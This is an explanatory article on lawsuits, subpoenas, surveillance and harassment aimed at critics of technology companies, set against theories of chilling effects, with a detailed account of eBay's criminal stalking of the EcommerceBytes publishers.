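# Harassment and intimidation of technology companies' critics, and its effect on debate about AI safety

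## What counts as intimidation of a critic, and what a chilling effect is

People who publicly criticise technology companies have faced lawsuits, official investigations, stalking and threats, and some of them work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). It is hard to judge whether such pressure silences anyone without first distinguishing it from ordinary disagreement. Suppose a researcher publishes a study which finds that a chatbot gives teenagers dangerous advice. One company responds by pointing out errors in the sample and releasing its own figures. Another company, in the middle of a lawsuit against somebody else, demands the researcher's private messages with colleagues, journalists and funders. The researcher suffers some embarrassment if the rebuttal is right and can answer it in an afternoon if it is wrong. The demand brings legal fees and weeks of work whether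 or not the study is sound, and it exposes everyone who wrote to the researcher in confidence.

### The terms

A **critic** is anyone who publicly says that a technology company's product or conduct is harmful or unsafe, such as a researcher, journalist, official, campaigner or former employee. A critic may be right or wrong. **Harassment** means repeated hostile acts aimed at a person, such as threats, abuse, stalking or publishing a home address. **Intimidation** means any act, lawful or not, that makes critics expect worse consequences for speaking out, in order to deter them. A stranger who sends a journalist abuse every night out of spite is harassing the journalist, but may not be trying to change what the journalist writes. A single lawyer's letter threatening ruinous damages can be intimidation.

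A **chilling effect** occurs when people hold back from lawful speech or research because they fear the consequences. According to Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment encyclopedia, the US Supreme Court developed the idea in cases about laws aimed at suspected communists. The encyclopedia's definition covers only fear of what a government may do, but private threats can have the same effect. In the abstract of *Fear and Free Speech* (2025), reprinted by LexBlog, the law professor Helen Norton argues that people who fear violence from other speakers also speak less, and speak differently, than they otherwise would.

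Most chilling effects begin with **self-censorship**, a person's decision to drop, soften, delay or anonymise what they would otherwise have said. **Spillover** is the chilling effect on people who were not targets, such as a doctoral student who reads about the demand for the researcher's messages and picks another topic.

Intimidation is an act meant to deter a critic, while a chilling effect is the result when fear keeps people from speaking. Either can occur without the other. Some critics carry on despite intimidation, and a company that sues over a real falsehood and wants only a correction may still frighten careful writers away from the subject.

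### The means of pressure

A **SLAPP**, or strategic lawsuit against public participation, is a suit used mainly to burden a speaker with the cost of defence. Penney (2025), in *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, credits the term to two University of Denver professors who noticed in the 1980s that large construction companies were threatening citizens who accused them of environmental abuses. An **anti-SLAPP law** lets a court dismiss such a suit early and often makes the plaintiff pay the defence costs. A **third-party subpoena** is a court-backed demand for documents or testimony from someone who is not a party to the lawsuit. A **civil investigative demand** is a similar demand for documents that a US agency issues before it files any case. A **non-disparagement agreement** is a contract in which a person, usually a departing employee, promises not to criticise the company. A **safe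 harbour** is a commitment, made by a company or set in law, not to pursue good-faith researchers who follow stated rules.

| Means of pressure | Who can use it | Is it lawful? |
|---|---|---|
| Covert surveillance | Companies, private investigators, states | Reading public posts usually is; surveillance meant to harass or frighten can be a US federal crime |
| Lawsuits | Any person or company that can afford to sue | Yes, if the claim has a basis; anti-SLAPP laws let courts end abusive suits early |
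| Subpoenas and agency demands | Parties to a lawsuit, legislative committees, prosecutors, regulators | Yes, within limits that courts enforce; officials may not use them to punish protected speech |
| Loss of data access | The platform that holds the data | Mostly yes; EU law imposes some transparency duties on platforms |
| Public denunciation that draws threats from followers | Anyone with a large audience, including executives and politicians | The denunciation usually is; the threats are not |
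| Dismissal and contracts | Current and former employers | Often yes; whistleblower laws protect some disclosures |
| Visa and funding decisions | Governments; for funding, also universities and donors | Governments have wide discretion, but US courts can block decisions that punish a viewpoint |

Few of these means are unlawful in themselves. Criminal law is clearest on surveillance. The US Code's section *Stalking* covers a person who crosses state lines intending to put someone under surveillance in order to harass or intimidate them, and whose conduct then, for example, puts the target in reasonable fear of death. The law is much less clear on visa decisions. US immigration law protects noncitizens from exclusion over speech that would be lawful in the United States, unless the Secretary of State personally determines that a compelling foreign policy interest requires excluding them.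 In *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026), the US District Court for the District of Columbia suspended a visa policy aimed at people who work on content moderation, because the policy probably burdened speech on the basis of viewpoint. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal Court Suspends Trump Immigration Policy Targeting Technology Researchers* (2026), a statement by the plaintiff's lawyers, acknowledges that the order is temporary.

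A lawful demand can burden its recipient even when it uncovers nothing. *Protecting Researchers from Harassment is Critical to Preserve Academic Freedom* (Iyer, 2024) describes the experience of Kate Starbird, a University of Washington researcher who faced a congressional investigation after attacks in partisan media. She needed a good deal of legal help to answer the requests and prepare for a hearing. Starbird pointed out that a tenured professor has job security and resources that many less established researchers lack, so the same request is a far heavier burden for some recipients than for others.

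### Why the line is hard to draw

Companies have legitimate reasons for much of what appears in the table. Critics make mistakes, and a few invent things. Companies may rebut a study, even harshly, and they may sue over a damaging falsehood. In a lawsuit, they may need evidence that only an outsider holds.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1069* (2024), an anti-SLAPP law for cross-border civil cases, tries to set out these distinctions. Member states had until 7 May 2026 to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/1069*. Under its preamble, courts should not apply its safeguards to, for example, a defendant who spread fabricated allegations in order to damage the claimant's reputation. A well-founded suit is not abusive, but a claim with some basis can be, as when someone who has suffered a minor violation of their rights demands a manifestly excessive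 sum. The directive's category is therefore narrower than intimidation as defined above, because it excludes a company that intimidates by bringing a sound claim chiefly to frighten other writers.

Scientists in contested fields faced the same difficulty earlier. In a 2016 commentary in *Nature*, the psychologists Stephan Lewandowsky and Dorothy Bishop proposed ten "red flags" for telling healthy scrutiny from campaigns that pose as scientific inquiry. No single flag is conclusive, according to the extract in the Genetic Literacy Project's *Science transparency* (2016). In *Transparency and Scrutiny vs. Harassment and Intimidation*, on the site Shaping Tomorrow's World, Lewandowsky explained the principle behind the flags, which is that researchers and the people who challenge them should follow the same rules of openness, including disclosure of conflicts of interest. He hesitated over motive,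 but argued that it matters in practice where the mere appearance of scientific disagreement delays regulation, as the tobacco industry understood. At first sight it should not matter, because other scholars can find and correct the flaws in a biased re-analysis.

A published reply, *Transparency much more complex*, called the scheme simplistic and short of firm evidence. One of its authors had attended the meeting that produced the scientists' testimonials about harassment, and the reply objected that these came from a narrow range of invited experts. That objection is fair, and it applies to any collection of victims' accounts, including those from critics of technology companies. It weakens the symmetry principle less, because that principle doesn't depend on testimonials. The principle also requires critics who demand openness from companies to accept reasonable questions about their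 own data and funding.

Courts have dealt more often with intimidation by government officials. The US Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that an official may criticise a view and try to persuade others against it, but may not use the power of the office to punish or suppress it. The Congressional Research Service notes that the line between persuasion and coercion is not always clear. To tell them apart, several appeals courts weigh four factors: the official's wording and tone, whether the official has regulatory authority, whether the audience took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned adverse consequences.

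Each side in the current disputes also accuses the other of coercion. When the State Department barred five people from the United States in December 2025, it said they had led efforts to coerce American platforms into censoring Americans. On that account, the critics were intimidating the platforms and the government was defending speech. This accusation deserves the same scrutiny as the critics' charges. A group that publishes research and urges advertisers to leave a platform can cost the platform money, but unlike a government, it cannot detain or deport anyone.

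### Purpose, proportion and effect on others

Three tests help to sort the cases. The first is whether the person or body applying the pressure wanted to deter criticism. Direct proof is rare, so courts look for signs. Those in the EU directive include excessive claims, several suits over similar matters, threats before or during the case, and delaying tactics in bad faith. In US law, government action taken to punish protected speech is called **retaliation**. In *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, said a plaintiff must show that they engaged in protected speech, that the government did something that would deter "a person of ordinary firmness" from speaking again, and that the speech caused the government's action. Courts begin by presuming that agencies act in good faith. The judges let stand a preliminary finding of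 probable retaliation, but they stressed how unusual the facts were. The record included an incoming agency chair's public promise to investigate advertiser boycotts, and few officials or companies leave evidence like that.

The test of proportion is whether the pressure fits the grievance that supposedly justifies it. A company that objects to one false sentence can reasonably ask for a correction and, if it sues, for the notes behind the sentence. That objection doesn't explain a demand for years of correspondence with every allied organisation. In the Media Matters case, the agency demanded all the group's documents about thirteen other entities, among much else, and omitted the legally required statement of what violation it was investigating. A broad demand alone is weak evidence of intimidation, since a serious allegation of fraud can justify a very large request.

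The remaining test is the effect on people other than the target. In April 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled for a network of anti-abortion pregnancy centres that had received a state subpoena for information about its donors. According to the summary by Greenfield, Henthorne and colleagues (2026), in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport*, the Court reasoned that the subpoena injured the organisation before any court had enforced it, because it would deter donors. Donors, sources and co-authors can withdraw even while the target keeps talking. Public debate and policy also suffer if the climate becomes so hostile that experts stop sharing results openly, according to *Protecting expert advice for the public*, a policy briefing for the Royal Society of Canada.

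Whether an act is intimidation depends on its purpose, and its proportionality is mainly evidence of that purpose. Its effect on others is a separate question, because an honest but clumsy investigation may frighten a whole field while a malicious lawsuit may frighten nobody.

### Why silence is hard to count

Articles that are never written leave no record, and researchers seldom announce that they have abandoned a project. A fall in published work on a subject may reflect lost funding, data or interest as easily as fear. A chilling effect can only be estimated, because measuring it would require knowing what the same people would have said if nobody had been threatened.

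Fear also makes chilling effects harder to document. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, whose members study technology's effects on society, gave sworn evidence in the visa case that it could not find members willing to speak publicly about their work or how the policy had affected it. One member who did testify appeared in the record only as "Member A". Penney argues that people sometimes conform to what seems safe without noticing, a problem that no questionnaire can fully overcome.

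A chilling effect is as likely to be overstated as understated. Someone who asks a court to strike down a policy has to show harm, and an advocacy group that raises money to defend critics benefits from reports of fear. Neither fact makes the reports false, but the people who come forward may not resemble those who stay quiet or were never worried.

American courts have not settled how much proof of a chilling effect to require. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), a challenge to army surveillance of domestic groups, the Supreme Court held that a "subjective" chill alone did not entitle anyone to sue, and it repeated the point in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013). In other cases it has accepted a credible threat of prosecution, or likely damage to a speaker's reputation, as enough. In 2021 it struck down a California rule on disclosing charities' donors, and the dissenting justices objected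 that the majority had required no evidence of an actual burden. The Texas Law Review article *Chill* (2026) concludes that the Court has never stated a test. Legal rulings are therefore a poor measure of how many people fell silent. Courts that ask what would deter a person of ordinary firmness are considering a hypothetical person, and a case can be dismissed for lack of standing even if some people did stop speaking.

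Five kinds of evidence bear on the question. Theory can explain how and when a threat to one person might deter others, but it can't show that it did. Criminal and court records can establish what a company or an official did, and sometimes why, because they contain admissions, internal documents and sworn statements. Case histories can set out the order of events around a single critic or research group, but they rarely reveal what would have happened without the threat. Surveys and interviews can record what people, including those never targeted, say they have dropped, softened or delayed. Measured behaviour, such as counts of publications, posts or page views before and after a threat, can show changes that nobody reports. These measurements are most convincing when they can be compared with those of a similar group that faced no threat.

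## How a threat to one critic could silence others

A lawsuit or threat usually targets one critic or a handful, so if others go quiet, the cause must be how they respond to what they have seen. Legal scholars offer two rival explanations. The older explanation is that bystanders decide speaking is not worth the risk of legal trouble. The newer one is that people who feel watched or threatened conform to what those around them seem to be doing.

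### Fear of legal trouble

The standard legal-risk explanation comes from Frederick Schauer, an American constitutional scholar. In *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (1978), he argued that the law can deter speech it allows because speakers cannot be sure a court will find their speech lawful. Legal rules are imprecise, judges and juries make mistakes, and nobody can reliably predict how a case will end. Even people who "know" their conduct is lawful must, if they are rational, allow for the chance of losing in court and for legal fees, which they may have to pay even if they win.

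*Chill* recounts that the US Supreme Court reasons in much the same way. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), an Alabama jury had awarded $500,000 to a Montgomery official over a newspaper advertisement that contained minor errors. The Court feared that critics of officials would hold back even true statements if they had to guarantee every fact, so it required officials who sue to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case about threats, the Court said people may censor themselves because they are unsure where the legal line falls, fear that the courts will get it wrong, or worry about the expense of a case.

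Schauer distinguished chilling effects from benign deterrence. A writer who drops a fabricated accusation for fear of a libel suit is benignly deterred, because the law intends that result. This distinction complicates any later count of articles, because criticism that disappears after a company sues may include some false claims.

His theory dealt with punishment by law, such as fines, prison, civil liability or the loss of a government benefit, but the reasoning applies just as well to any other uncertain and harmful consequence.

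### A worked example

Schauer considered the chilling effect a branch of decision theory, the study of how a rational person chooses under uncertainty. His account implies that a speaker publishes if the benefit exceeds the expected cost, which is the chance of being sued multiplied by the cost of defending the suit.

In this invented example, a small nonprofit has finished a lawful report on a chatbot company. Publishing would bring it benefits worth 5,000 dollars. Defending a lawsuit would cost 500,000 dollars, though the nonprofit is sure it would win. It first puts the chance of a suit at 0.2 percent, which makes the expected legal cost 1,000 dollars. Then the company sues another group over a similar report, and the nonprofit raises its estimate to 2 percent. The expected cost is now 10,000 dollars, more than the benefit of publishing, even though nobody has threatened the nonprofit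 and its report is the same.

| Invented case | Chance of a suit | Cost of defence | Expected cost | Benefit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the other group is sued | 0.2% | $500,000 | $1,000 | $5,000 | Publish |
| After the other group is sued | 2% | $500,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 | Stay silent |
| After, with an anti-SLAPP law | 2% | $50,000 | $1,000 | $5,000 | Publish |

Without the anti-SLAPP law, the nonprofit stops publishing once it puts the chance of a suit above 1 percent. The law ends the case early, which cuts the cost of defence to a tenth and raises that threshold to 10 percent. This is enough to keep a bystander publishing if it has only read about a lawsuit. It may not be enough for a group that has received a lawyer's letter and puts its chance of being sued at 30 percent, since its expected cost would be 15,000 dollars. Such a law therefore does more to stop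 a threat from silencing others than to reassure the person threatened, unless it also makes the plaintiff pay the defence costs.

The arithmetic probably understates how cautious a small group would be. It treats a 2 percent chance of losing 500,000 dollars as equivalent to a certain bill for 10,000. A group with a yearly budget of 300,000 dollars could pay that bill but would not survive the loss, so it would sensibly fall silent well before the risk reached 1 percent. Groups also have to guess at the risk, and one widely reported lawsuit may raise their estimate far more than it raises the risk itself.

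A lawsuit's effect on other critics can matter more to the company than the outcome of the case. If thirty groups revise their estimates as the nonprofit did, one lawsuit stops thirty reports, even if the company eventually loses.

The nonprofit counts only the 5,000 dollars it would gain. If the report were worth a further 200,000 dollars to parents, regulators and other readers, the total benefit of publishing it would far exceed the expected cost, but the nonprofit would bear all of that cost and receive a small fraction of the benefit. *Chill* bases much of its case for special legal protection on this gap, because speech benefits its audience and society as well as the speaker. The Supreme Court has applied similar reasoning to advertising, which it thinks is harder to deter because advertisers speak for profit. If that is right, a critic would give up before a company facing the same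 legal risks, because the company can recover its legal fees through sales.

### Conformity under threat

In *Understanding Chilling Effects* (2022), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney rejects much of this. He argues that people seldom know the law well enough to be frightened by it and seldom make the calculation that Schauer describes. He notes that research on whether legal penalties deter crime has found effects that one review called "modest to negligible". He adds that people hold back even when they face no legal penalty, as when readers turned away from Wikipedia articles on terrorism after the 2013 revelations about US government surveillance.

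The evidence from crime applies only partly to critics. A newspaper with lawyers and libel insurance comes much closer to calculating its risks than most people who commit crimes do. The evidence is a stronger objection to the theory when the critic is a lone researcher or a former employee.

Penney starts instead from social psychology. People who are unsure what to do look at what others do and approve of, partly to get the answer right and partly to avoid rejection. In a 1930s experiment, Muzafer Sherif put people in a dark room and asked how far a point of light had moved. The light was stationary but appeared to move. People on their own gave widely differing answers, while people in groups of three settled on similar ones and kept to them when later tested alone.

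In *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, the introduction to his 2025 book *Chilling Effects*, Penney names four things that strengthen this tendency: being observed, uncertainty, a personal threat, and the presence of someone with power or authority. Their effects accumulate. On this account, a researcher who notices that respected colleagues have stopped naming a certain company could begin to treat that caution as normal professional behaviour, even if she never estimates the chance of a lawsuit.

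Penney's account also covers victims of harassment, who look to the law for protection rather than fearing it. In *Counterman*, the Supreme Court overturned a stalking conviction to avoid chilling lawful speech. Penney objects that the Court ignored the chilling effect on the victim, a musician who lived in fear, cancelled concerts and gave up her singing career.

### Where the accounts disagree

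Schauer and Penney disagree most clearly about vague laws that apply to everyone. Schauer considers them a classic cause of chilling effects, but Penney expects them to have only a weak effect, because most people do not know what such laws require. He also cites experiments by Yuval Feldman and Alon Harel in which people facing ambiguous rules tended to read them in their own favour.

The two accounts largely agree about personal legal threats. Penney expects these threats to have the strongest effects, and in Schauer's terms a lawyer's letter sharply raises the chance of a suit. In an online study that Penney published in 2017, participants reported the least chilling in response to a new law on online speech, more in response to surveillance, and the most in response to a personal legal threat, as he had expected. From these results he drew a "chilling effects curve" that rises as the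 threat becomes more personal. The study recorded people's responses to scenarios rather than their actual conduct, and the curve rests on three scenarios that differ in more than how personal they are. The upper end of the curve also can't distinguish between the two theories, because both predict a strong effect there.

A better test would hold one of the causes fixed while the other changes. Suppose a foundation promises to pay every legal bill a group of critics might face. If fear of legal costs kept them quiet, they should start speaking again, but if they were conforming, many should stay quiet for as long as their colleagues do. Or suppose a few respected critics carry on in public while the legal risk stays the same. If the others were conforming, they should follow. If legal risk kept them quiet, they should follow only if they conclude that the danger was smaller than they had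 thought.

Schauer's original theory does not cover abuse and threats of violence, but it can easily be extended by counting fear of injury or distress as another deterrent. Youn (2013), in an article on private action and the chilling effect, uses a general formula that allows this, in which some possible consequence deters a person from some action. The extension makes the theory more realistic but also harder to refute, because a researcher can always add another deterrent to explain a silence.

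### Four predictions and a contrary one

Together, the two accounts support four predictions about critics of technology companies. The most basic is that a threat to one critic should also affect how others behave, especially those who resemble the target, such as people who study the same company or use the same methods. This prediction fails if the target's close colleagues behave no differently from researchers in unrelated fields.

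Threats are also likely to have a stronger effect on people without lawyers or institutions behind them. In the worked example, the same 500,000 dollars would close the nonprofit but would be a manageable expense for a large newspaper. Penney adds that women and members of racial and sexual minorities are disproportionately victims of online harassment, so its effects will be unequal too. This prediction about resources could be wrong, since rich institutions have more to lose and may prove more timid.

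The third prediction is that critics will more often change their topic, tone or name than stop altogether. This fits Norton's point that frightened people speak differently as well as less. For example, suppose the nonprofit could publish its report without naming the company, which would lower the benefit to 3,000 dollars and the chance of a suit to 0.1 percent. The expected cost would be 500 dollars, so the nonprofit would do better to publish the softened report than to stay silent. Someone who only counted publications would then find no chilling effect, even though the report left out the company's name, the fact readers most needed.

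Finally, the effects should outlast a court victory. If a group spends $500,000 to win its case, onlookers learn about the bill as well as the verdict. *Chill* points out that a court sometimes blocks a law only as it applies to the person who sued, so the law can still deter everybody else. A victory that sets a clear precedent and makes the plaintiff pay should reduce the legal risk for others. If they stay quiet even after such a victory, that would favour Penney's account, since the people in Sherif's experiment kept the group's answer after the group had gone.

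Threats could instead backfire. A lawsuit may bring a little-known critic attention, donations and allies, and may persuade the public that the company has something to hide. This is known as the Streisand effect, after the singer Barbra Streisand, whose 2003 lawsuit over an aerial photograph of her house made the picture famous. These gains raise the benefit of speaking. If being sued brought a group 20,000 dollars in new donations, it could rationally keep speaking at a risk that would otherwise have silenced it.

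Those donations go to the group that was sued, but other groups see the danger without receiving the money. A threat can therefore make its target more outspoken while discouraging others in the field from speaking. Evidence of backfire contradicts the spillover prediction only if it shows that criticism increased among people who were never threatened. Famous cases are a poor guide here, because threats that work seldom make the news.

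### Can anyone disprove a chilling effect?

Sceptics complain that a chilling effect is easy to allege and almost impossible to refute. Their complaint matters to lawyers because, as Childress observes in *The Empty Concept of Self-Censorship*, much of American free speech law is based on the fear of censorship.

Sceptics of chilling effects can point to the Supreme Court's inconsistency over proof. In *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972), reporters argued that their confidential sources would stop talking if courts could force journalists to testify, and the Court dismissed the claim as largely speculative. In a later case about public money for election candidates in Arizona, it accepted a chilling effect without proof and remarked that "it is never easy to prove a negative". *Chill* concludes that whether justices accept such claims depends on whether they like the speech at issue. Penney cites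 the law professor David Sklansky, who found little evidence that surveillance chills behaviour, although many academics believe it does.

One reply is that the law should guard against the risk of silence without waiting for proof, because the public cannot get back speech it never heard. This is a reasonable argument for a legal rule, but it is not evidence that anyone fell silent in a particular case.

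Another reply is that researchers can measure chilling effects. *Measuring the Chilling Effect* (Canes-Wrone and Dorf, 2015) attempts this, and Penney lists some twenty other studies. He argues that the question is now how chilling effects work, not whether they exist. But most of the studies he lists concern the surveillance of ordinary internet users. They make it plausible that fear can change what people read and say, but they do not show that suing one critic of a technology company quiets the others.

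Both theories can also be made to fit almost any result. Under the legal account, researchers can explain any silence by assuming that the person thought the risk was high enough. Penney's account allows for silence, bland agreement or more extreme speech, depending on what a person's group regards as normal, so defiance would also support it if the group was defiant. Researchers can avoid this problem only by establishing people's estimates of the risk, or the norms of their group, before looking at how they behaved.

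## Covert campaigns by companies: criminal cases and admissions

Critics who receive anonymous abuse sometimes suspect a company, but they can rarely prove it. The clearest exception is eBay, whose security staff stalked and threatened a married couple who published a newsletter for online sellers in August 2019. The company has since admitted the facts in detail. Hewlett-Packard, Uber and ByteDance have acknowledged less serious acts or plans aimed at journalists.

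### eBay and the Steiners

Ina and David Steiner founded EcommerceBytes, a website and newsletter about companies such as eBay and Amazon, in 1999 and run it from Natick, Massachusetts. She reports and edits, and he is the publisher. The fullest account of what eBay did to them is the statement of facts in the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, which the company signed in January 2024. eBay accepted the statement as true and promised not to contradict it in public. Both sides' lawyers negotiated the text, so it may leave things out, but eBay had little reason to concede anything it could have disproved. The agreement refers to executives only by number, but Patti Saris, the federal judge in the couple's civil suit, names them in *Memorandum and Order* (2025).

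By the spring of 2019 the newsletter was irritating eBay's leaders. In April Ina Steiner reported that the chief executive, Devin Wenig, earned 152 times as much as an average employee, and the head of communications, Steve Wymer, texted Wenig, "we are going to crush this lady". In May she reported that Wenig had commissioned a pub on the company's campus, modelled on a New York bar. An anonymous Twitter user called Fidomaster was also mocking the company. Jim Baugh, eBay's head of security, falsely told Wymer that Fidomaster was David Steiner or someone close to him.

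eBay's leaders rarely complained that the newsletter was wrong. In March a communications employee reported that Ina Steiner had ignored a correction. But Wymer privately described one of her May articles as "shockingly reasonable", and in June he conceded that he could not complain about her pointing out "fair bumps in our road". He had also asked a public relations consultant how to fight back. The consultant suggested either promoting friendly articles that would push EcommerceBytes down the search results, or closing the Steiners' eBay accounts for breaking the terms of use. eBay did neither. Ten days before those suggestions arrived, Baugh had sent Brian Gilbert, a retired police captain on his team, to Natick, where Gilbert wrote "Fidomaster" on the couple's fence.

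The main campaign began after Ina Steiner published an article on 1 August about eBay's lawsuit accusing Amazon of poaching its sellers. She suggested that the suit might not be the best way to keep sellers from leaving. Thirty-three minutes later Wenig texted Wymer: "If we are ever going to take her down ..now is the time." Wymer passed the message to Baugh, called Steiner a "biased troll who needs to get BURNED DOWN", and promised to manage "any bad fall out". On 7 August Baugh asked Wymer whether neutralising the website within two weeks would suit him, and Wymer replied that he wanted "to see ashes".

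Baugh and six members of his team then did the following:

- **Deliveries.** They sent the couple live spiders, fly larvae, cockroaches, a bloody pig mask, a funeral wreath and a book about surviving the death of a spouse. They ordered pizza to arrive at 4:30 in the morning, with payment due at the door, and had pornographic magazines in David Steiner's name sent to the neighbours.
- **Online threats.** Stephanie Popp, a manager, posed on Twitter as an angry eBay seller with a skeleton mask for a profile picture. She sent Ina Steiner abuse, published her address and telephone number, and staged a conversation between false accounts about paying her a visit. Somebody on the team also advertised the house on Craigslist, a classified-advertising site, as the home of a couple seeking sexual partners.
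- **Surveillance.** Baugh, his colleague David Harville and an analyst flew to Boston to put a GPS tracker on the Steiners' car. They found it locked in the garage, so Harville bought tools to break in. The team followed David Steiner around town in rented vehicles and carried on after he had noticed, in order to frighten him.

According to the statement of facts, the purposes of the harassment included distracting the Steiners from publishing, changing their coverage of eBay and finding material to discredit them. Under what the team called the White Knight Strategy, Gilbert would phone the couple as a helpful eBay employee and offer help against the harassment that he and his colleagues were committing. A prosecutor's sentencing memorandum described the harassment as a way to identify and discredit Fidomaster.

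The Steiners were terrified to leave home. Saris noted that during the surveillance they went out seven times, each time because they had to, and stayed in on their wedding anniversary. They reported the surveillance to the Natick police, who traced the rental cars to the team's hotel. Baugh had already ordered a false report saying that the couple had threatened eBay staff, and his instruction was to "make it up". Gilbert lied to the police, and several members of the team lied to eBay's own investigators and deleted messages.

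### Who ordered it

Wenig has denied knowing anything about the harassment. His lawyers argued that "take her down" naturally meant lawful action such as a public rebuttal, as Durkin Richer (2022) reported in *Former eBay exec gets 5 years in jail for sending spiders*. Baugh's lawyers said that executives, including Wenig, had put "intense, relentless pressure" on him and that the company then discarded him. The prosecutor, Seth Kosto, replied that nobody above Baugh had told him to threaten and stalk the couple anonymously.

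Baugh went further when he testified in the civil case in 2025. He said that Wendy Jones, the senior vice president he reported to, asked him to deal with the Steiners "off the radar" and said she did not want the details. He also said that Wymer told him the only thing that mattered was that it stopped, and promised support from the top if legal trouble followed. His account calls for caution because Saris was deciding whether the case should go to trial, so she had to read disputed evidence in the Steiners' favour. Baugh also had an incentive, since the couple had agreed to drop a claim of about $200 million against him in exchange for his testimony, as the trade journalist Liz Morton reported in *eBay, Ex-Execs Face Trial In Cyberstalking Scandal*.

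The written messages are better evidence. They establish that Wenig wanted Ina Steiner taken down, and that Wymer told a security chief with intelligence training to do whatever it took. They do not establish that either man knew about the spiders or the surveillance at the time. Wymer's later actions count against him. When an employee forwarded him the police's request for help, he answered that he did not want eBay to engage. Two days later Baugh wrote to him about an "Op on our friend in Boston" and asked for "top cover", and the two men spoke for about ten minutes. Investigators later found that message and others missing from Wymer's phones, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Information*, the formal charge against eBay. Saris held that a jury could find that Wymer had "ratified the conduct", according to *Lawsuit of Natick couple harassed by eBay can go to trial* (2025), but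 the case settled before any jury considered the question.

An executive who wants a critic stopped and asks not to hear the details can start a campaign without ordering any particular act. The executive's responsibility is then hard to prove, even with thousands of pages of evidence.

### Sentences, the company's penalty and the civil suit

Prosecutors charged seven former eBay employees, all from the security team, and all seven pleaded guilty. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *7 former eBay employees charged in harassment campaign against journalists* reports the outcome of each case.

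| Defendant | Position | Guilty plea | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jim Baugh | Head of safety and security | April 2022 | 57 months in prison |
| David Harville | Director of global resiliency | May 2022 | 24 months in prison |
| Philip Cooke | Security manager | October 2020 | 18 months in prison |
| Stephanie Popp | Intelligence manager | October 2020 | A year and a day in prison |
| Stephanie Stockwell | Intelligence manager | October 2020 | Two years' probation, one of them confined at home |
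| Veronica Zea | Contract analyst | October 2020 | Two years' probation, one of them confined at home |
| Brian Gilbert | Special operations manager | October 2020 | Time served and a year's probation |

Gilbert avoided a longer sentence because he had inoperable cancer. At his sentencing in July 2024, the acting US attorney, Joshua Levy, said the prosecution was over (Fortune, 2024). It ended without charges against Wenig, Wymer or Jones.

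eBay said in 2020 that it had known nothing of the campaign until the police contacted it in August 2019. It began an internal investigation two days after the first police request, put three people on leave within ten days and dismissed staff that September. It fired Wymer for cause and let Jones retire with full benefits. The board asked Wenig to resign, partly because of the crimes. The company then praised him in public and paid him more than $40 million in severance. The prosecutors recorded this in the agreement alongside the credit they gave eBay for cooperating fully.

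Under that agreement eBay faced six felony charges: four of stalking, one of witness tampering and one of obstructing the investigation. It paid $3 million, which was the most the law allowed but less than a tenth of what it had paid its departing chief executive. It also accepted an outside compliance monitor for three years. If eBay keeps to the terms, the prosecutors will drop the charges.

The Steiners had sued in July 2021. Saris allowed most of their case to proceed, including a claim of false imprisonment. She reasoned that a jury could find the defendants had confined the couple to their home and car through "surveillance and intimidation", according to Law360's *EBay Former Execs Must Face Bulk Of Harassment Case* (2025). The parties reached a tentative settlement in February 2026, days before the trial. That agreement fell through in June, and they reached a new one on 27 July.

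The final settlement is worth $55.7 million. The Steiners receive $46.15 million from eBay, $2 million from Wenig, $500,000 from Jones and $50,000 from Wymer, and another $7 million goes to charities (Willingham, 2026, *eBay will pay nearly $50 million after employees reportedly sent a Massachusetts couple threats*). The couple insisted on a settlement without a confidentiality clause, so they may discuss what happened. eBay apologised again, acknowledged the "unprofessional tone" of the three executives' messages, and said the conduct did not represent its culture.

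### What happened to the newsletter

The Steiners kept publishing. When Baugh and Harville were sentenced to prison, the head of the FBI's Boston office said that the couple "did not let their fear silence them" (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Two Former eBay Executives Sentenced to Prison for Cyberstalking*). EcommerceBytes (2024) covered eBay's agreement with prosecutors the day it was filed, and the site still led with eBay news in January 2026. Ina Steiner announced the couple's settlement with eBay in *EcommerceBytes Publishers Settle Lawsuit with eBay* (2026).

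The couple's publication survived, but the campaign may still have affected it. In their complaint, the couple described a "stifling effect on their reporting" and claimed that frightened sources had stopped talking to them, and that they lost stories, readers and advertisers as a result. The lawsuit tested this claim of spillover unusually directly. eBay's lawyers argued that the couple could protect their sources' identities or seek damages for losing those sources, but not both. They offered to let only outside counsel see the names.

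Morton's *eBay Demands Identities Of EcommerceBytes Sources In $100M+ Cyberstalking Suit* quotes Law360's report of a September 2024 hearing at which the Steiners' lawyer conceded that they could not identify a single lost source. The magistrate judge summarized their position as a belief that such sources must exist. The traffic figures did not support their case either. The site had advertised more than 600,000 visitors a month, but the figures in the court filings were well below that in many months even before 2019, and changes to Google's rankings could explain some of any later fall. In August 2025, after Saris had rejected a separate claim for lost consulting fees, the couple withdrew their remaining claims for economic loss.

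The Steiners did not name any source who was frightened into silence, but this is weak evidence that none existed, because such people seldom come forward. They did produce letters from readers who asked to remain anonymous because they feared retaliation by eBay. Withholding their names was a form of self-censorship, but these readers still sent their criticism. Some may have had other reasons to fear eBay, since it can suspend a seller's account.

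eBay's lawyers also tried to show that the newsletter had been unfair. They found a 2012 email in which David Steiner said he liked the tactic of running negative stories until eBay answered. Ina Steiner testified that they had never done this and that she had not taken the email seriously. Even if they had, a biased newsletter would justify a rebuttal or, at most, a libel suit.

### Phone records, private lives and app data

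In 2005 and 2006 Hewlett-Packard, the computer maker, hired investigators to learn which of its directors was leaking boardroom discussions to journalists. The investigators obtained the telephone records of directors and nine journalists by pretending to be the account holders, a trick called pretexting. They also emailed one reporter a file with hidden tracking software, hoping to see where she forwarded it. The scheme became public because a director, Tom Perkins, resigned in protest and pressed the company to disclose why.

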